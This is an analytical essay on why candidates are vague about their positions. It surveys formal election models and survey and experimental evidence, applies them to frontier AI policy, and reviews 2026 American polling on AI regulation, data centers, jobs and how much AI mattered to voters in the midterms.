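*Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections* (Alesina and Holden, 2008) adds campaign donations to a model of an election between two candidates, with a donor at each end of the policy spectrum. Each candidate announces a range of policies, the donors decide how much to give, voters choose, and the winner carries out any policy within the announced range. Campaign spending moves the median voter toward the candidate who spends. A candidate can therefore gain votes by moving toward the middle, or by moving toward a donor and spending the donor's money.

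If everyone knew what each candidate really wanted, the candidates would have no reason to announce ranges, and donations would only move their positions further apart. If the two sides were evenly matched, the donations would cancel out, and each candidate would still win half the time. Risk-averse voters would be worse off because the two possible policies would be further apart.

Announcing a range becomes useful when voters and donors don't know a candidate's true position. Suppose a candidate on the light-regulation side of the AI policy scale could be at either 3 or 5, and the donor on that side is at 0. A candidate who admitted to being at 5 would lose donations, and one who admitted to being at 3 would lose centrist voters. If both announce "3 to 5", voters and donors can't tell them apart and treat each as something in between.

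For this to work, a candidate must have a better chance of winning with a reputation for being in between than with a reputation for being either a 3 or a 5. Alesina and Holden could show this only in a case where each extra dollar of donations does more than the one before. When they assumed that the median voter was equally likely to be anywhere within a fixed range, one of the two types always wanted to break away. They suspect the result requires increasing returns to donations, but say those returns may start to fall once total spending is high enough. Extra AI money in a race already full of advertising might therefore not have this effect.

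AI politics has rich donors, with one funding network that favors light federal rules and a rival group that favors stricter ones. But in the model each donor gives only to the candidate on its own side, whereas an AI group can support candidates in both parties. The claim that donors pull candidates apart is also disputed. *Polarized Contributions but Convergent Agendas* (Drautzburg, Livshits and Wright, 2026) presents a model in which candidates' agendas converge even when donors are polarized. If so, candidates have less need for vagueness to cover the gap between their donors and their voters.

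Alesina and Holden also show how primaries can produce vagueness without any donations. A candidate who doesn't yet know the other party's nominee may want to keep a range of positions open and choose one later for the general election. This reason disappears if the nominee is already known. They add that a long voting record makes vagueness harder, which gives newcomers an advantage. On frontier AI, many long-serving members of Congress are nearly newcomers too, but a few recorded votes would change that.

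### Telling different groups different truths

Titova drops the assumption that everyone hears the same message. A challenger knows what policy they would deliver, but voters don't. The challenger sends each group a message, which must be true but can leave things out. The groups then vote, and the winner's policy takes effect.

Suppose current policy is at 5 on the AI line, and that 30% of voters want 4, 40% want 5 and 30% want 7. The challenger's policy is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. No public message can win, because the voters at 5 already have what they want and the other two groups want policy to move in opposite directions.

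A challenger can win by privately giving some voters a more precise message than others. Suppose the challenger's policy is between 3 and 6. The voters at 4 hear this range, while the voters at 7 hear only that the policy is between 3 and 9. With quadratic loss, both groups expect to lose as much under the challenger as they do under current policy, which is 1 for the voters at 4 and 4 for the voters at 7. Both are therefore just willing to vote for the challenger, who wins with 60% of the vote. This happens 30% of the time, which is the chance that the policy lies between 3 and 6. If the voters at 7 also heard the narrower range, their expected loss would rise to 7 and they would vote against the challenger.

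Vagueness helps the challenger more when voters are more extreme. If the voters at 7 wanted 7.5 instead, the challenger's chance of winning would rise from 30% to about 34%, because those voters would be unhappier with current policy and would accept a wider range of alternatives.

In an old example of private campaigning, John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign sent Black churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights. A candidate today could express opposition to licensing to software founders and support for mandatory incident reports to worried parents. Both statements could be true, but neither audience would know the candidate's full position.

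The result depends on voters being able to verify the messages, for instance against a bill the candidate has sponsored. It also assumes that only the challenger advertises privately. Titova notes that voters learn everything in models where the two candidates have the same ability to do so. She proposes publishing every political ad. Journalists who report what a candidate told each audience would have a similar effect, and a national politician's remarks about AI rarely stay private for long.

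### Keeping a free hand in office

Aragonès and Neeman (1996), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, assume that candidates want to win and also want few promises to keep afterwards. Their reasons are that politicians may be unsure what they will want later, that having options may be valuable in itself, and that politicians may be able to offer lobbyists an uncommitted policy in return for support. In the model, two candidates choose general stances at the same time, see each other's stance, and then choose how specific to be. Voters, who dislike vagueness, then vote.

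Suppose winning with a precise platform is worth 1 to a candidate, and winning with a vague one is worth 1.5. If both candidates take a centrist stance, both have to be precise, because otherwise the vaguer one would lose the centrist voters. Each wins half the time, so the expected payoff is 0.5. Now suppose one of them joins the supporters of a pause in AI development, who have a 40% chance of being a majority. The candidates are now different enough that voters choose by stance, so neither loses votes by being vague. The candidate who moved expects 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, more than the original 0.5, and the one who stayed expects 0.9. Moving gives a higher expected payoff than staying whenever the chance of a pause majority is above one in three.

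Aragonès and Neeman compare this to two shops that locate far apart so that both can charge more. The same result follows from the dividing-point formula, in which vagueness loses a candidate fewer votes the further apart the candidates are. In a second version, with positions on a line, candidates who care enough about freedom both take stances outside the range where the median voter could be. Their platforms are so wide that they overlap, so the two could adopt the same policy in office. Voters gain nothing from any of this, and Aragonès and Neeman note that the same model would describe candidates who choose how corrupt to be.

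Candidates could plausibly want flexibility in office on frontier AI, since a politician elected in 2026 could hardly know which rules they would want for the AI models of 2028. The first stage of the model is less plausible, because candidates have to commit to different stances before they choose how specific to be. In the model, candidates who chose both at once would never take different stances. American parties have committed to different stances on abortion and taxes, but the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and each party is divided over whether rules should be much stricter.

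### When voters want some discretion

Voters may also benefit from giving a politician some freedom. In *Electoral ambiguity and political representation* (2017), Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton model two candidates who each announce a set of one or more policies. The median voter chooses between the candidates. After the election, the winner learns what circumstances require and must pick a policy from the announced set. Everyone wants policy to suit the circumstances, but each candidate wants it somewhat stricter or looser than voters do. The size of this difference is the candidate's bias, b, which voters know.

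Suppose the right AI policy will be either 3 or 7, with equal probability, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules. It might be 3 if the dangerous abilities of new models prove easy to contain, and 7 if they don't. A candidate who promises 5 will be off by 2 either way, so under quadratic loss voters lose 4. A politician who makes no promise and has a bias b toward strict rules would choose 3 + b or 7 + b, depending on which policy is right, and voters would lose b². Voters therefore prefer no promise when the bias is below 2. If the right policy were going to be 4 or 6, voters would lose only 1 from a promise of 5, so they would prefer no promise only when the bias is below 1. Voters should accept more bias when the right policy is harder to predict.

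Voters can do better still if the candidate promises not to go above 7 but is otherwise free. The limit has no effect when the right policy is 3, but it removes the bias completely when the right policy is 7, so the average loss is b²/2.

| Bias toward strict rules | Promise of 5 | Free hand | Free up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 |

In this two-case example, a platform that allowed only 3 and 7 would beat all of these if the bias were below 2, because the politician would always choose the right one. Kartik and colleagues allow the right policy to be anywhere within an interval. In their model, the best platform for voters is a range with a limit on the side toward which the candidate leans. A candidate with no bias needs no limit, and the limit tightens as the bias grows until the candidate has to promise a single policy.

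In a summary for the American Journal of Political Science, Kartik and colleagues list real promises of this kind. In 2008 Barack Obama guaranteed that no family making less than $250,000 would see a tax increase, and in 2012 Mitt Romney said that Social Security reform would not affect people at or near retirement. Similarly, on AI, a candidate whom voters suspect of being soft on companies could promise at least mandatory incident reports, and one they suspect of being too strict could promise not to require licenses for small developers.

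However, the candidates write the platforms. Suppose candidate A has a bias of 1 toward strict rules, candidate B has a bias of 3 toward loose ones, and each can offer only a single policy or a range. B's best offer to voters is a single policy of 5, which gives them a loss of 4. A can ask for a completely free hand, which gives voters a loss of 1, and win. Voters would have preferred A to accept the limit of 7, but B is too unattractive to force A to do so. If B's bias were 1.2, B could promise never to go below 3, which would give voters a loss of 0.72, and A would have to accept a limit of about 7.7. A would have to offer 7 only if the two were equally biased.

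The same thing happens in the full model, as Kartik and colleagues showed in slides from 2015. The more moderate candidate wins and is vaguer than voters would like, except in special cases such as equally biased candidates. Vague candidates may therefore often win because of the same advantage that lets them be vague, rather than because of their vagueness. Kartik and colleagues used this result in *Does fortune favour the vague in election campaigns?* (2017), written just before that year's British election, to predict that Theresa May's Conservatives, who began the campaign far ahead, would offer less detailed proposals than their opponents. The Conservatives then lost their majority, so their advantage was less secure than it looked.

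The theory also fits Galindo-Silva's finding that centrist European parties are blurrier than others. But Galindo-Silva found no support for the idea that centrist parties blur their positions because they value flexibility in office. The test used positions on general economic and social issues, where the right policy may change less from year to year than it does on AI, so it doesn't rule out that parties are vague about AI for this reason.

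Of these models, this one gives the strongest reason to leave a position on frontier AI open, because new AI systems can change the problem within a single term. It fits less well in two respects. First, the winning candidate in the model learns what the right policy is, whereas a president could finish a term with experts still arguing about how likely loss of control is. Second, members of Congress don't set policy alone, so a candidate's freedom to act may matter less than what the party can agree on.

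Second, the announced range in the model is binding, and voters know its limits. Voters can't tell the limits of a candidate's range from a word like "guardrails". In the model, a candidate who says nothing is in effect asking for full discretion, which voters should grant only to someone who wants almost exactly what they want.

Kartik and colleagues also rule out conditional commitments, such as promising 3 in one case and 7 in the other. They acknowledge in their slides that voters would do better with such promises, which would reduce the loss to zero in the example. But in the model only the winner learns the circumstances, so voters couldn't check whether the politician had kept the promise. With frontier AI, voters could also see some of the relevant facts, such as a major incident or a published test result.

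## How do real voters react to vague candidates?

The models' conclusions differ partly because their assumptions about voters differ. Political scientists have tested several of these assumptions on real people, using questions about public spending, taxes, war and health care. The results apply to frontier AI only by analogy.

### A vague candidate against a precise one

Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, surveyed 1,001 American adults in August 2007. Respondents chose a position on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease, then chose repeatedly between two candidates. One candidate took an exact position, such as a medium increase. The other wanted to increase services, or to decrease them, without saying by how much, which left three of the seven points open. In a second round, the vague candidate's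 three points were nearer the middle of the scale. Half the respondents saw candidates identified by letters, and half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

On average across all match-ups, the vague candidate won half of the choices, with or without party labels. Vagueness therefore did not visibly hurt candidates overall, but respondents behaved very differently from case to case.

Suppose a voter is in the middle of the scale, at 4, and the vague candidate wants an unspecified decrease, which means 5, 6 or 7. A precise candidate could stand at 2, on the opposite side of the voter, or at 6, in the middle of the vague candidate's range. Either way, the precise candidate is 2 steps from the voter and the vague one is 1, 2 or 3 steps away, so the two cases are identical if only distance matters. A voter with quadratic loss would lose 4 under the precise candidate and an expected 4.67 under the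 vague one, and should choose the precise candidate in both cases.

When the two candidates were on opposite sides of the voter and equally far away, 64% of respondents chose the vague one when no party labels were shown, and 62% did when they were. When the precise candidate stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range, those shares were only 32% and 50%. Some of these respondents agreed exactly with the precise candidate and had nothing to gain by choosing the vague one, but leaving them out raises the figures only to 34% and 52%.

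Voters' attitudes to risk therefore can't explain the whole pattern. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that when the candidates differed only in precision, respondents may have read the description as a criticism of the vague candidate. A rival in a real campaign would try to create the same impression. In the 1984 Democratic primaries, Gary Hart did well with vague positions until Walter Mondale asked him in a televised debate, "Where's the beef?"

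Tomz and Van Houweling also showed the same people matching pairs in which a precise candidate at the middle of the range replaced the vague one. Without party labels, vagueness attracted 39 of the 207 people it could have won over and repelled 35 of the 275 it could have driven away, a net gain of 0.8 percentage points. With labels, the gain was 2.1 points. When the candidates were about equally close to the voter, the gains were 2.6 points without labels and 3.6 with them. The margins of error on all four gains include zero, so the safest conclusion is that moderate vagueness did little harm.

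Vagueness put off some people more than others. Without party labels, those who said they preferred to avoid risks were about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate. So were those who felt extremely sure of their own position, although the margin of error for that group just includes zero. With party labels, both differences fell to about 5 points, which could be due to chance. If the pattern holds for AI, a vague candidate should lose the least support among people who haven't made up their minds.

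### Hoping for the best from one's own party

The survey also asked people to guess where a vague candidate would really end up. Without party labels, the average guess was close to the middle of the candidate's range. With labels, Democrats and Republicans placed a vague candidate from their own party 0.32 steps closer to their own position than the middle of the range. They placed a vague candidate from the other party 0.11 steps further away than the middle, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

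This kind of optimism can offset the loss from variance. With quadratic loss, the voter at 5 on the AI line preferred a clear candidate at 7 (a loss of 4) to a vague one equally likely to be at 4 or 8 (an expected loss of 5). If the vague candidate belongs to the voter's party, and the voter gives 75% to position 4 and 25% to position 8, the expected loss falls to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3, and the voter prefers the vague candidate.

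Any probability above 62.5% for position 4 would be enough for the voter to prefer the vague candidate. At 62.5%, the vague candidate's average position is 5.5, half a step closer to the voter than before. Tomz and Van Houweling measured optimism of about that size, 0.32 steps on a seven-point scale, which corresponds to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary party loyalty might therefore just offset the disadvantage of vagueness in this example, but not if the vague candidate's range were wider or the clear rival stood at 6.

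Partisan optimism also appeared in a few people's choices. Tomz and Van Houweling compared how 114 people chose when their own party's candidate was precise and when that candidate was vague. When the candidate was vague, 7 of the 14 who had preferred the other party's candidate switched to their own party's, and 1 of the remaining 100 switched away. This net gain of six people, or 5.3 points, is the study's strongest evidence that vagueness wins votes. Among supporters of the other party, a vague candidate gained four people and lost four.

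### Whom vagueness helps

*Clear as Black and White*, by Spencer Piston, Yanna Krupnikov, Kerri Milita and John Barry Ryan, used an experiment to test more directly whether voters assume that a vague candidate agrees with them. According to Pacific Standard's *Black Candidates Are Punished for Ambiguous Rhetoric*, 526 nonblack Americans completed two surveys two weeks apart, which the researchers presented as separate studies. The first recorded respondents' own positions, so the researchers could see whether people later attributed those positions to a vague candidate. The candidates were all men, and the researchers varied their race. *Clear as Black and White* reports that vagueness raised support for white candidates but not for Black ones, because respondents were less likely to assume that a vague Black candidate agreed with them. A party therefore can't count on voters to make this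 optimistic assumption about every candidate.

*Do voters prefer clear party positions over ambiguous ones* (2023), an unpublished conference paper, describes a survey experiment that varied how vague and how inconsistent each party's position was on nuclear power, social housing and the economy. Inconsistent positions made people rate a party lower. Vague positions lowered a party's ratings among people who agreed with it and raised them among people who didn't.

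The lottery model gives the same result. Suppose a candidate supports licensing, at 7, but says only "guardrails", so that voters think 4 and 7 are equally likely. With quadratic loss, this vagueness raises the expected loss of a voter at 7 from 0 to 4.5 and lowers that of a voter at 4 from 9 to 4.5. It wins votes only if the voter at 4 has no better option. A rival who clearly stands at 4 would still get that vote, and the candidate would have disappointed the voter at 7 without gaining the voter at 4.

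Tolvanen, James Tremewan and Alexander Wagner ran a laboratory election that gives some support to Tolvanen's theory that voters on both sides think a vague candidate secretly agrees with them. *Ambiguous platforms and correlated preferences* (2022) reports that candidates often chose ambiguous platforms and that these won notable support. As the theory predicts, ambiguous platforms were more popular among noncentrist voters when one of the candidates was a known centrist. Laboratory candidates have no voting records or allies that could reveal their real positions, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism can work than that it often works in real elections.

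The effect is harder to find with a real politician. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None* used a survey experiment to study Senator Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential race. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination. It hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents, and it also made her less popular relative to Donald Trump. Tomz and Van Houweling had thought that vagueness might help in primaries, because voters could be hopeful about every candidate from their own party. But Harris's primary rivals were also Democrats, so party loyalty gave Democratic voters no reason to favor her over them.

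The type of issue may matter too. Illinois State University reports that Milita found clarity matters most to how voters judge a candidate's leadership when the issue is a social or cultural one that expresses core values. Milita also found that vagueness didn't protect officials from a backlash over unpopular decisions. Voters could see frontier AI as a technical question about testing or a moral one about who should hold power, and vagueness would probably be safer with those who see it as technical.

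### What candidates seem to expect

Simas had earlier worked with Milita and Ryan on a study of the websites of candidates for the House of Representatives in 2006 and 2008. They recorded whether each website took a clear position on the Iraq War, said something ambiguous such as "I support the troops", or didn't mention the war. Ryan (2013) points out that websites are useful because campaigns decide what to post without being prompted by a reporter.

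When the war mattered a lot to voters, candidates who agreed with their district tended to be clear. Those who disagreed with it were more likely to be ambiguous than clear, and most likely to be silent. When the war mattered less, candidates were more likely to be ambiguous than clear whatever their district thought. Ryan argues that this was because a clear statement brought no benefit, and events might have made it look wrong.

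Candidates' experience also affected what they said about the war. Incumbents, who could run on their name and their service to the district, mostly said nothing about it. Candidates who had never won an election were more likely to say something, though it was often vague. Those who had won some other office, such as a seat in a state legislature, followed their districts most closely. They avoided substance when fewer than half of voters shared their general outlook, and were the most likely of all to take a clear stand when more than half did.

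This is evidence about what politicians think voters will reward, and politicians can be wrong. It also shows why comparing the election results of clear and vague candidates can mislead. If candidates are clear mainly where voters already agree with them, clear candidates will tend to win even if clarity doesn't help them. Underdogs bias the comparison in the other direction, because some of them take clear positions in races they would have lost anyway.

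### Votes for European parties

Somer-Topcu (2014), in *Everything to Everyone*, used election results to study what happens when a party tries to appeal to very different groups at once. The data cover 60 parties in nine Western European countries and 241 changes in vote share between consecutive elections. Voters in surveys placed each party on a left–right scale, and Somer-Topcu treated disagreement among them as a sign of broad appeal. The disagreement score is 0 if everyone put the party in the same place and 1 if the answers were spread evenly over the scale. Actual scores ran from 0.19 to 0.72.

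A 0.1 rise in this score was associated with a gain of about 2.3 percentage points in vote share, after controlling for the economy, whether the party was in government and lasting differences between parties. That is a large gain, given that the average party's vote changed by 3.3 points between elections. Moving one step toward the average voter's position was associated with a loss of 2.4 points. In a second set of surveys, Somer-Topcu also found that voters saw parties with broad appeals as closer to themselves than the parties actually were. Tomz and Van Houweling's respondents made a similar mistake about their own party's vague candidates.

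The result is weaker evidence about vague wording than it may seem, because a party can appeal broadly without being vague. Before the 2001 Danish election, the Liberal Party promised more generous parental leave and hospital budgets while demanding stricter immigration rules, then won a landslide. Both positions were reasonably clear, but they appealed to different people. A party could do the same on AI by supporting strict liability and opposing licensing. Germany's Social Democrats came closer to mixed messages in 2013, when they combined a left-wing manifesto with a centrist candidate for chancellor. Their vote rose from 23% to 25.7%, but they remained behind the Christian Democrats.

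The direction of causation is also uncertain. Voters who come to like a party for other reasons, such as a new leader, may see its position as closer to their own. Disagreement about its position would then rise because the party had become popular. The Swedish Moderates' score rose by 0.08 in 2006, when they changed their economic policy under a new leader, and they gained 11 points. By Somer-Topcu's estimate, the broader appeal would account for only about 2 of those points.

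Bräuninger and Giger measured the ambiguity of party manifestos from 14 Western European democracies using a variant of Wordscores, a method that estimates a text's political position from the words it uses. Platforms became more ambiguous as the preferences of ordinary voters and of a party's core supporters moved apart. Bräuninger and Giger conclude that ambiguity can win elections, especially where partisan lines are strong. That conclusion depends more heavily on their model than the finding about when parties are ambiguous, which comes from the manifestos.

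Rovny argued in 2012, using data on more than 100 parties in 14 European countries, that parties emphasize the issues on which they hold extreme positions and blur the rest. Galindo-Silva also cites a 2020 study by Han, who found that parties in polarized European countries were clearer on their main issues and less clear on secondary ones. Frontier AI is a secondary issue for almost every party, so if this pattern holds, most parties will be unclear about it whether or not voters reward vagueness.

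Galindo-Silva doubts that this explains why centrist parties are the blurriest. If it did, much of the pattern should come from single-issue parties that take vague, moderate positions on everything else, and the data didn't support that. The data gave more support to Galindo-Silva's own explanation, that centrists seem safer. Centrist parties outside government were blurrier in countries where extreme parties had recently governed and the economy had been unstable. Both explanations could still be partly right, because the data could miss blurring on a single new issue.

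Supporters at the extremes may also be less forgiving of ambiguity. Lo and colleagues, whose work Galindo-Silva reviews, used manifestos to estimate the clarity of 74 parties in four countries and found that more extreme parties tended to be clearer. They suggest that voters far from the center see ambiguity as a lack of commitment. If so, a party that wants the votes of people who favor a ban on superintelligence has little to gain from vague promises of "guardrails".

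### Who decides what counts as vague?

Some of these findings conflict because the researchers measured different things. Before the experiments of 2007, most evidence came from election surveys, and their results were inconsistent. Bartels found that voters in the 1980 presidential election disliked uncertainty about candidates' positions. Campbell found that it had no discernible direct effect on elections between 1968 and 1980. Berinsky and Lewis, who measured uncertainty in much the same way as Bartels, concluded that most American voters were neutral about risk.

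Tomz and Van Houweling explain why such surveys are hard to interpret. People pay more attention to candidates they like, so a popular candidate's positions will seem clearer even if they are no more precise than other candidates' positions. People may also read their own views into a favorite's vague statements and then report that the favorite was clear. Both effects make vagueness seem more harmful to candidates than it is. But candidates also avoid being vague with audiences who would punish them for it, which could make vagueness seem less harmful.

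The surveys also measured voters' uncertainty, which has several causes besides what a candidate says. In a 2008 survey of 983 people, Tomz and Van Houweling asked what John McCain and Barack Obama had said about government services. About 51% hadn't heard McCain say anything about them, and 40% hadn't heard Obama. A clear statement and a vague one would have had the same effect on these people. Among those who had heard something, about half thought each candidate had taken an exact position.

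Tomz and Van Houweling then coded what candidates said about tax levels in the 2007 and 2008 debates. Of 429 statements, 48% were exact, 41% gave a direction but no amount, and 10% left open whether taxes would change at all. Only 1% gave no direction. The vagueness in the experiments was therefore fairly typical of real campaigns, at least on taxes, but the experiments don't show how voters react to a candidate who gives no direction.

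Somer-Topcu's measure of ambiguity, disagreement among voters, has a different weakness. It makes a party look perfectly clear when voters are all very unsure of its position but make the same best guess, and ambiguous when they are all certain but place it differently. Surveying experts instead does not solve the problem. Galindo-Silva compared experts' direct ratings of parties' blurriness with how much the experts disagreed about where parties stood. The correlation was 0.5 on economic issues and only 0.14 on social ones, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

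Political messages can seem almost unambiguous, depending on how ambiguity is measured. Sharma and Bhatt (2026), in *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences*, analyzed 5,000 posts that 505 members of Congress made on Twitter and Facebook in 2013 and 2014. Coders had sorted the posts by type of message, partisan tone and intended audience. Sharma and Bhatt measured clarity as the share of coders who chose the most common answer, which averaged more than 0.99 on all three questions. The clearest exception was posts about constituency matters. Agreement on their audience was 1.79 percentage points lower than for attacks on opponents, perhaps because a post about a local event can also be meant to impress people elsewhere.

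Most of that agreement comes from the way the score works. A post coded by only one person automatically scores 1, and only 159 of the 5,000 posts had two or more coders. If all the disagreement was in those 159 posts, the overall averages imply that agreement on them was between 0.81 and 0.88, depending on the question. Two coders who disagree score about 0.5, so coders must have split on roughly a quarter to a third of these posts, or slightly more for partisan tone. The 159 posts may have been unusually difficult, so we can't infer a rate for all political posts from them.

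The coders also weren't asked whether a post took a clear position on policy. "We need guardrails on AI" is easy to classify as a policy message with a neutral tone and a national audience, and it would get a perfect score without specifying what the rules should be. The coders in the website study did have to judge whether a statement was clear, ambiguous or silent on the war itself, and all three agreed on only 61% of 774 statements.

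| Study | Sign of ambiguity | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tomz and Van Houweling, experiments | A range of positions set by the researchers | Real voters seldom know the limits of the range |
| Website study that Ryan describes | Coders judge a statement unclear | Coders often disagree |
| Somer-Topcu | Voters disagree about a party's position | Popularity or inattention can cause disagreement |
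| Galindo-Silva | Experts rate a party as blurry | Experts may put parties they can't place in the center |
| Bräuninger and Giger | Wording of manifestos | Leaders may say something different |
| Sharma and Bhatt | Coders disagree about type, tone or audience | A post can be easy to classify and still contain no policy |

None of these measures records what a politician intended. Tomz and Van Houweling found that Hillary Clinton was the most ambiguous Democrat in the tax debates of 2007 and 2008. She refused to commit to a plan for one tax, saying the issue was "extremely complicated", and declined to take a position on another before bipartisan talks had begun. A coder can mark both answers as vague, but can't tell whether Clinton was undecided or had a plan she expected would lose votes.

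## What do voters want done about AI, and how firmly do they hold those views?

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI. But a party deciding how clear to be also needs to know which rules voters favor, who they want to enforce them, how much they care about the issue, and how certain they are of their views. Polling on these points gives candidates much less reason to be specific.

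### More rules and a slower pace

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of 1,397 adults polled by telephone on 19–23 March thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025, while 13% thought it was doing enough. Quinnipiac's results have no category for people who think the government does too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes that category, and reported that 8% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July said "too much", 68% "too little" and 22% "about the right amount".

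Other pollsters got similar answers to different questions. In a mid-May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). About two-thirds of adults called AI bad for society in a September poll by Marquette University's law school, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). More than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats told Ipsos that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow down, according to AI Directory.

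The share of people who think AI is moving too fast varies by pollster. It was 71% in a May poll that YouGov (2026) describes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports only half in a September poll. Few people think AI is moving too slowly (8% in the AP-NORC poll, 2% in YouGov's). In December the AI policy publication Transformer headlined its own poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown", in the same series as Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026). But a slowdown could come from a treaty, a pause or long waits for licenses, so support for one, like support for "more regulation", doesn't show which policy voters want.

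### When the question names a rule

Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports a January 2025 AI Policy Institute survey of 1,228 people. About 73% of respondents, and 74% of Republicans, favored mandatory safety measures for advanced models, with a government board approving each model before release. Support was lower, at 56% overall and 48% among Republicans, for having Congress authorize the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested advanced models. Many people in both parties were unsure about the institute, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the difference.

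The table sets three general questions beside a more specific question from the same pollster.

| What people supported | All | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public ahead of innovation | 80% | 83% | 77% | Balara |
| Coordinating with other countries on AI | 51% | about 60% | about 40% | Balara |
| More regulation than now ("too little") | 68% | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
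| Federal government leading, not states | 52% | 57% | 47% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Safety rules and approval before release | 73% | 74% | 74% | Transformer |
| Authorizing the AI Safety Institute | 56% | 63% | 48% | Transformer |

A majority of Republicans backed each general idea, but less than half backed each specific one. Democratic support was also lower for each specific idea but stayed above half. A Republican candidate who names a specific rule therefore risks splitting the party's voters, while a Democrat mostly doesn't.

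Naming China has a similar effect. In December 2025, about eight in ten voters told Fox News they preferred careful development of AI to racing China. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reported that Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42% when asked in a May 2026 poll to choose between making AI safe and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, "even if it means fewer safeguards". In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

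The polling on preemption is the most confusing. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI and only 15% wanted the states to. But the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" to preemption in three surveys during 2025. In December 2025, Tavern Research polled 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes preemption. The poll found that 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed preemption, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI Rules*. It asked about a bill to "prevent states from regulating AI", which is an unflattering description. These findings can be consistent, because a voter can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to override state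 laws. A promise of "a national standard" appeals to that voter without specifying whether state laws would survive.

None of these questions shows where the median voter stands on the 0-to-10 line. Federal law requires so little of AI companies that a voter at 2 and a voter at 9 would both say the government has done too little. One question in the January 2025 survey gives a rough idea. It asked people to choose between banning the development of more powerful AI and having no regulation, and 48% chose the ban while 18% chose no regulation. If no regulation is at 0 and the ban is at 10, people who pick the option closer to their own view would choose the ban only if their ideal point is above 5. Most of those who chose either option would then want something stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which is at about 4. But a third chose neither, and some who picked the ban may have thought it sounded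 safer.

### Data centers, jobs, children and catastrophe

Opposition to data centers changed faster than any other attitude in 2026. Annenberg found that 49% of adults opposed new ones in their area in February and March, and 61% in June and July. Among Republicans the share rose from 39% to 54%. In Quinnipiac's March poll, people opposed one in their community by 65% to 24%. Opponents were then shown three possible reasons, which did not include fear of AI itself, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good tended to oppose data centers nearby, so the two attitudes are connected. But most of the polling evidence on data centers concerns bills and water.

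Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce job openings, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. A CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May also found that most expected fewer jobs. In Annenberg's survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment, 61% on children's safety online and 69% on privacy.

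Annenberg asked about 13 areas of life, none of which was loss of control, cyberattacks or weapons. AP-NORC's question about human control comes closer to frontier AI risk, but people can think human control is important without thinking that anyone is likely to lose it, and the phrase also covers a doctor checking an AI's diagnosis. In a YouGov poll on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These figures don't distinguish concern about extinction from concern about unemployment. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press for its story on the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator*, but his first concern was losing work to self-driving trucks.

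### How much AI counts in the vote

AI seems much more important to voters when pollsters ask about it directly. In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that regulating AI was urgent. But McGuire noted in *The Coming AI Backlash*, a mid-2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI policy did not appear in Gallup's latest tracking of the issues Americans consider most important.

The November elections fit that pattern. In Stagwell's *November Harvard CAPS / Harris Poll* (2026), 23% of midterm voters named inflation and the cost of living as their top factor, followed by democracy and jobs at 10% each. The economy and the state of democracy also ranked first and second in the exit poll that CBS News (2026) published. Economic concerns led NBC's exit poll as well, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* (2026).

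Data centers mattered to more voters. CBS News reported that they were a major factor for over half of voters, and The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) puts the figure at 56%, citing Time. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, published on Election Day, found that 42% of registered voters called limits on data center construction very important or their most important issue. But a voter can have many "major factors". Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

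In a survey that addressed clarity more directly, 81% of voters said it was essential or important that presidential candidates in 2028 have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, according to Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*. This is weak evidence that vagueness would hurt a candidate. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, and the question combined regulation with jobs, which voters care about anyway. The result also doesn't show whether they would desert their own party if it had no plan.

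### How settled these views are

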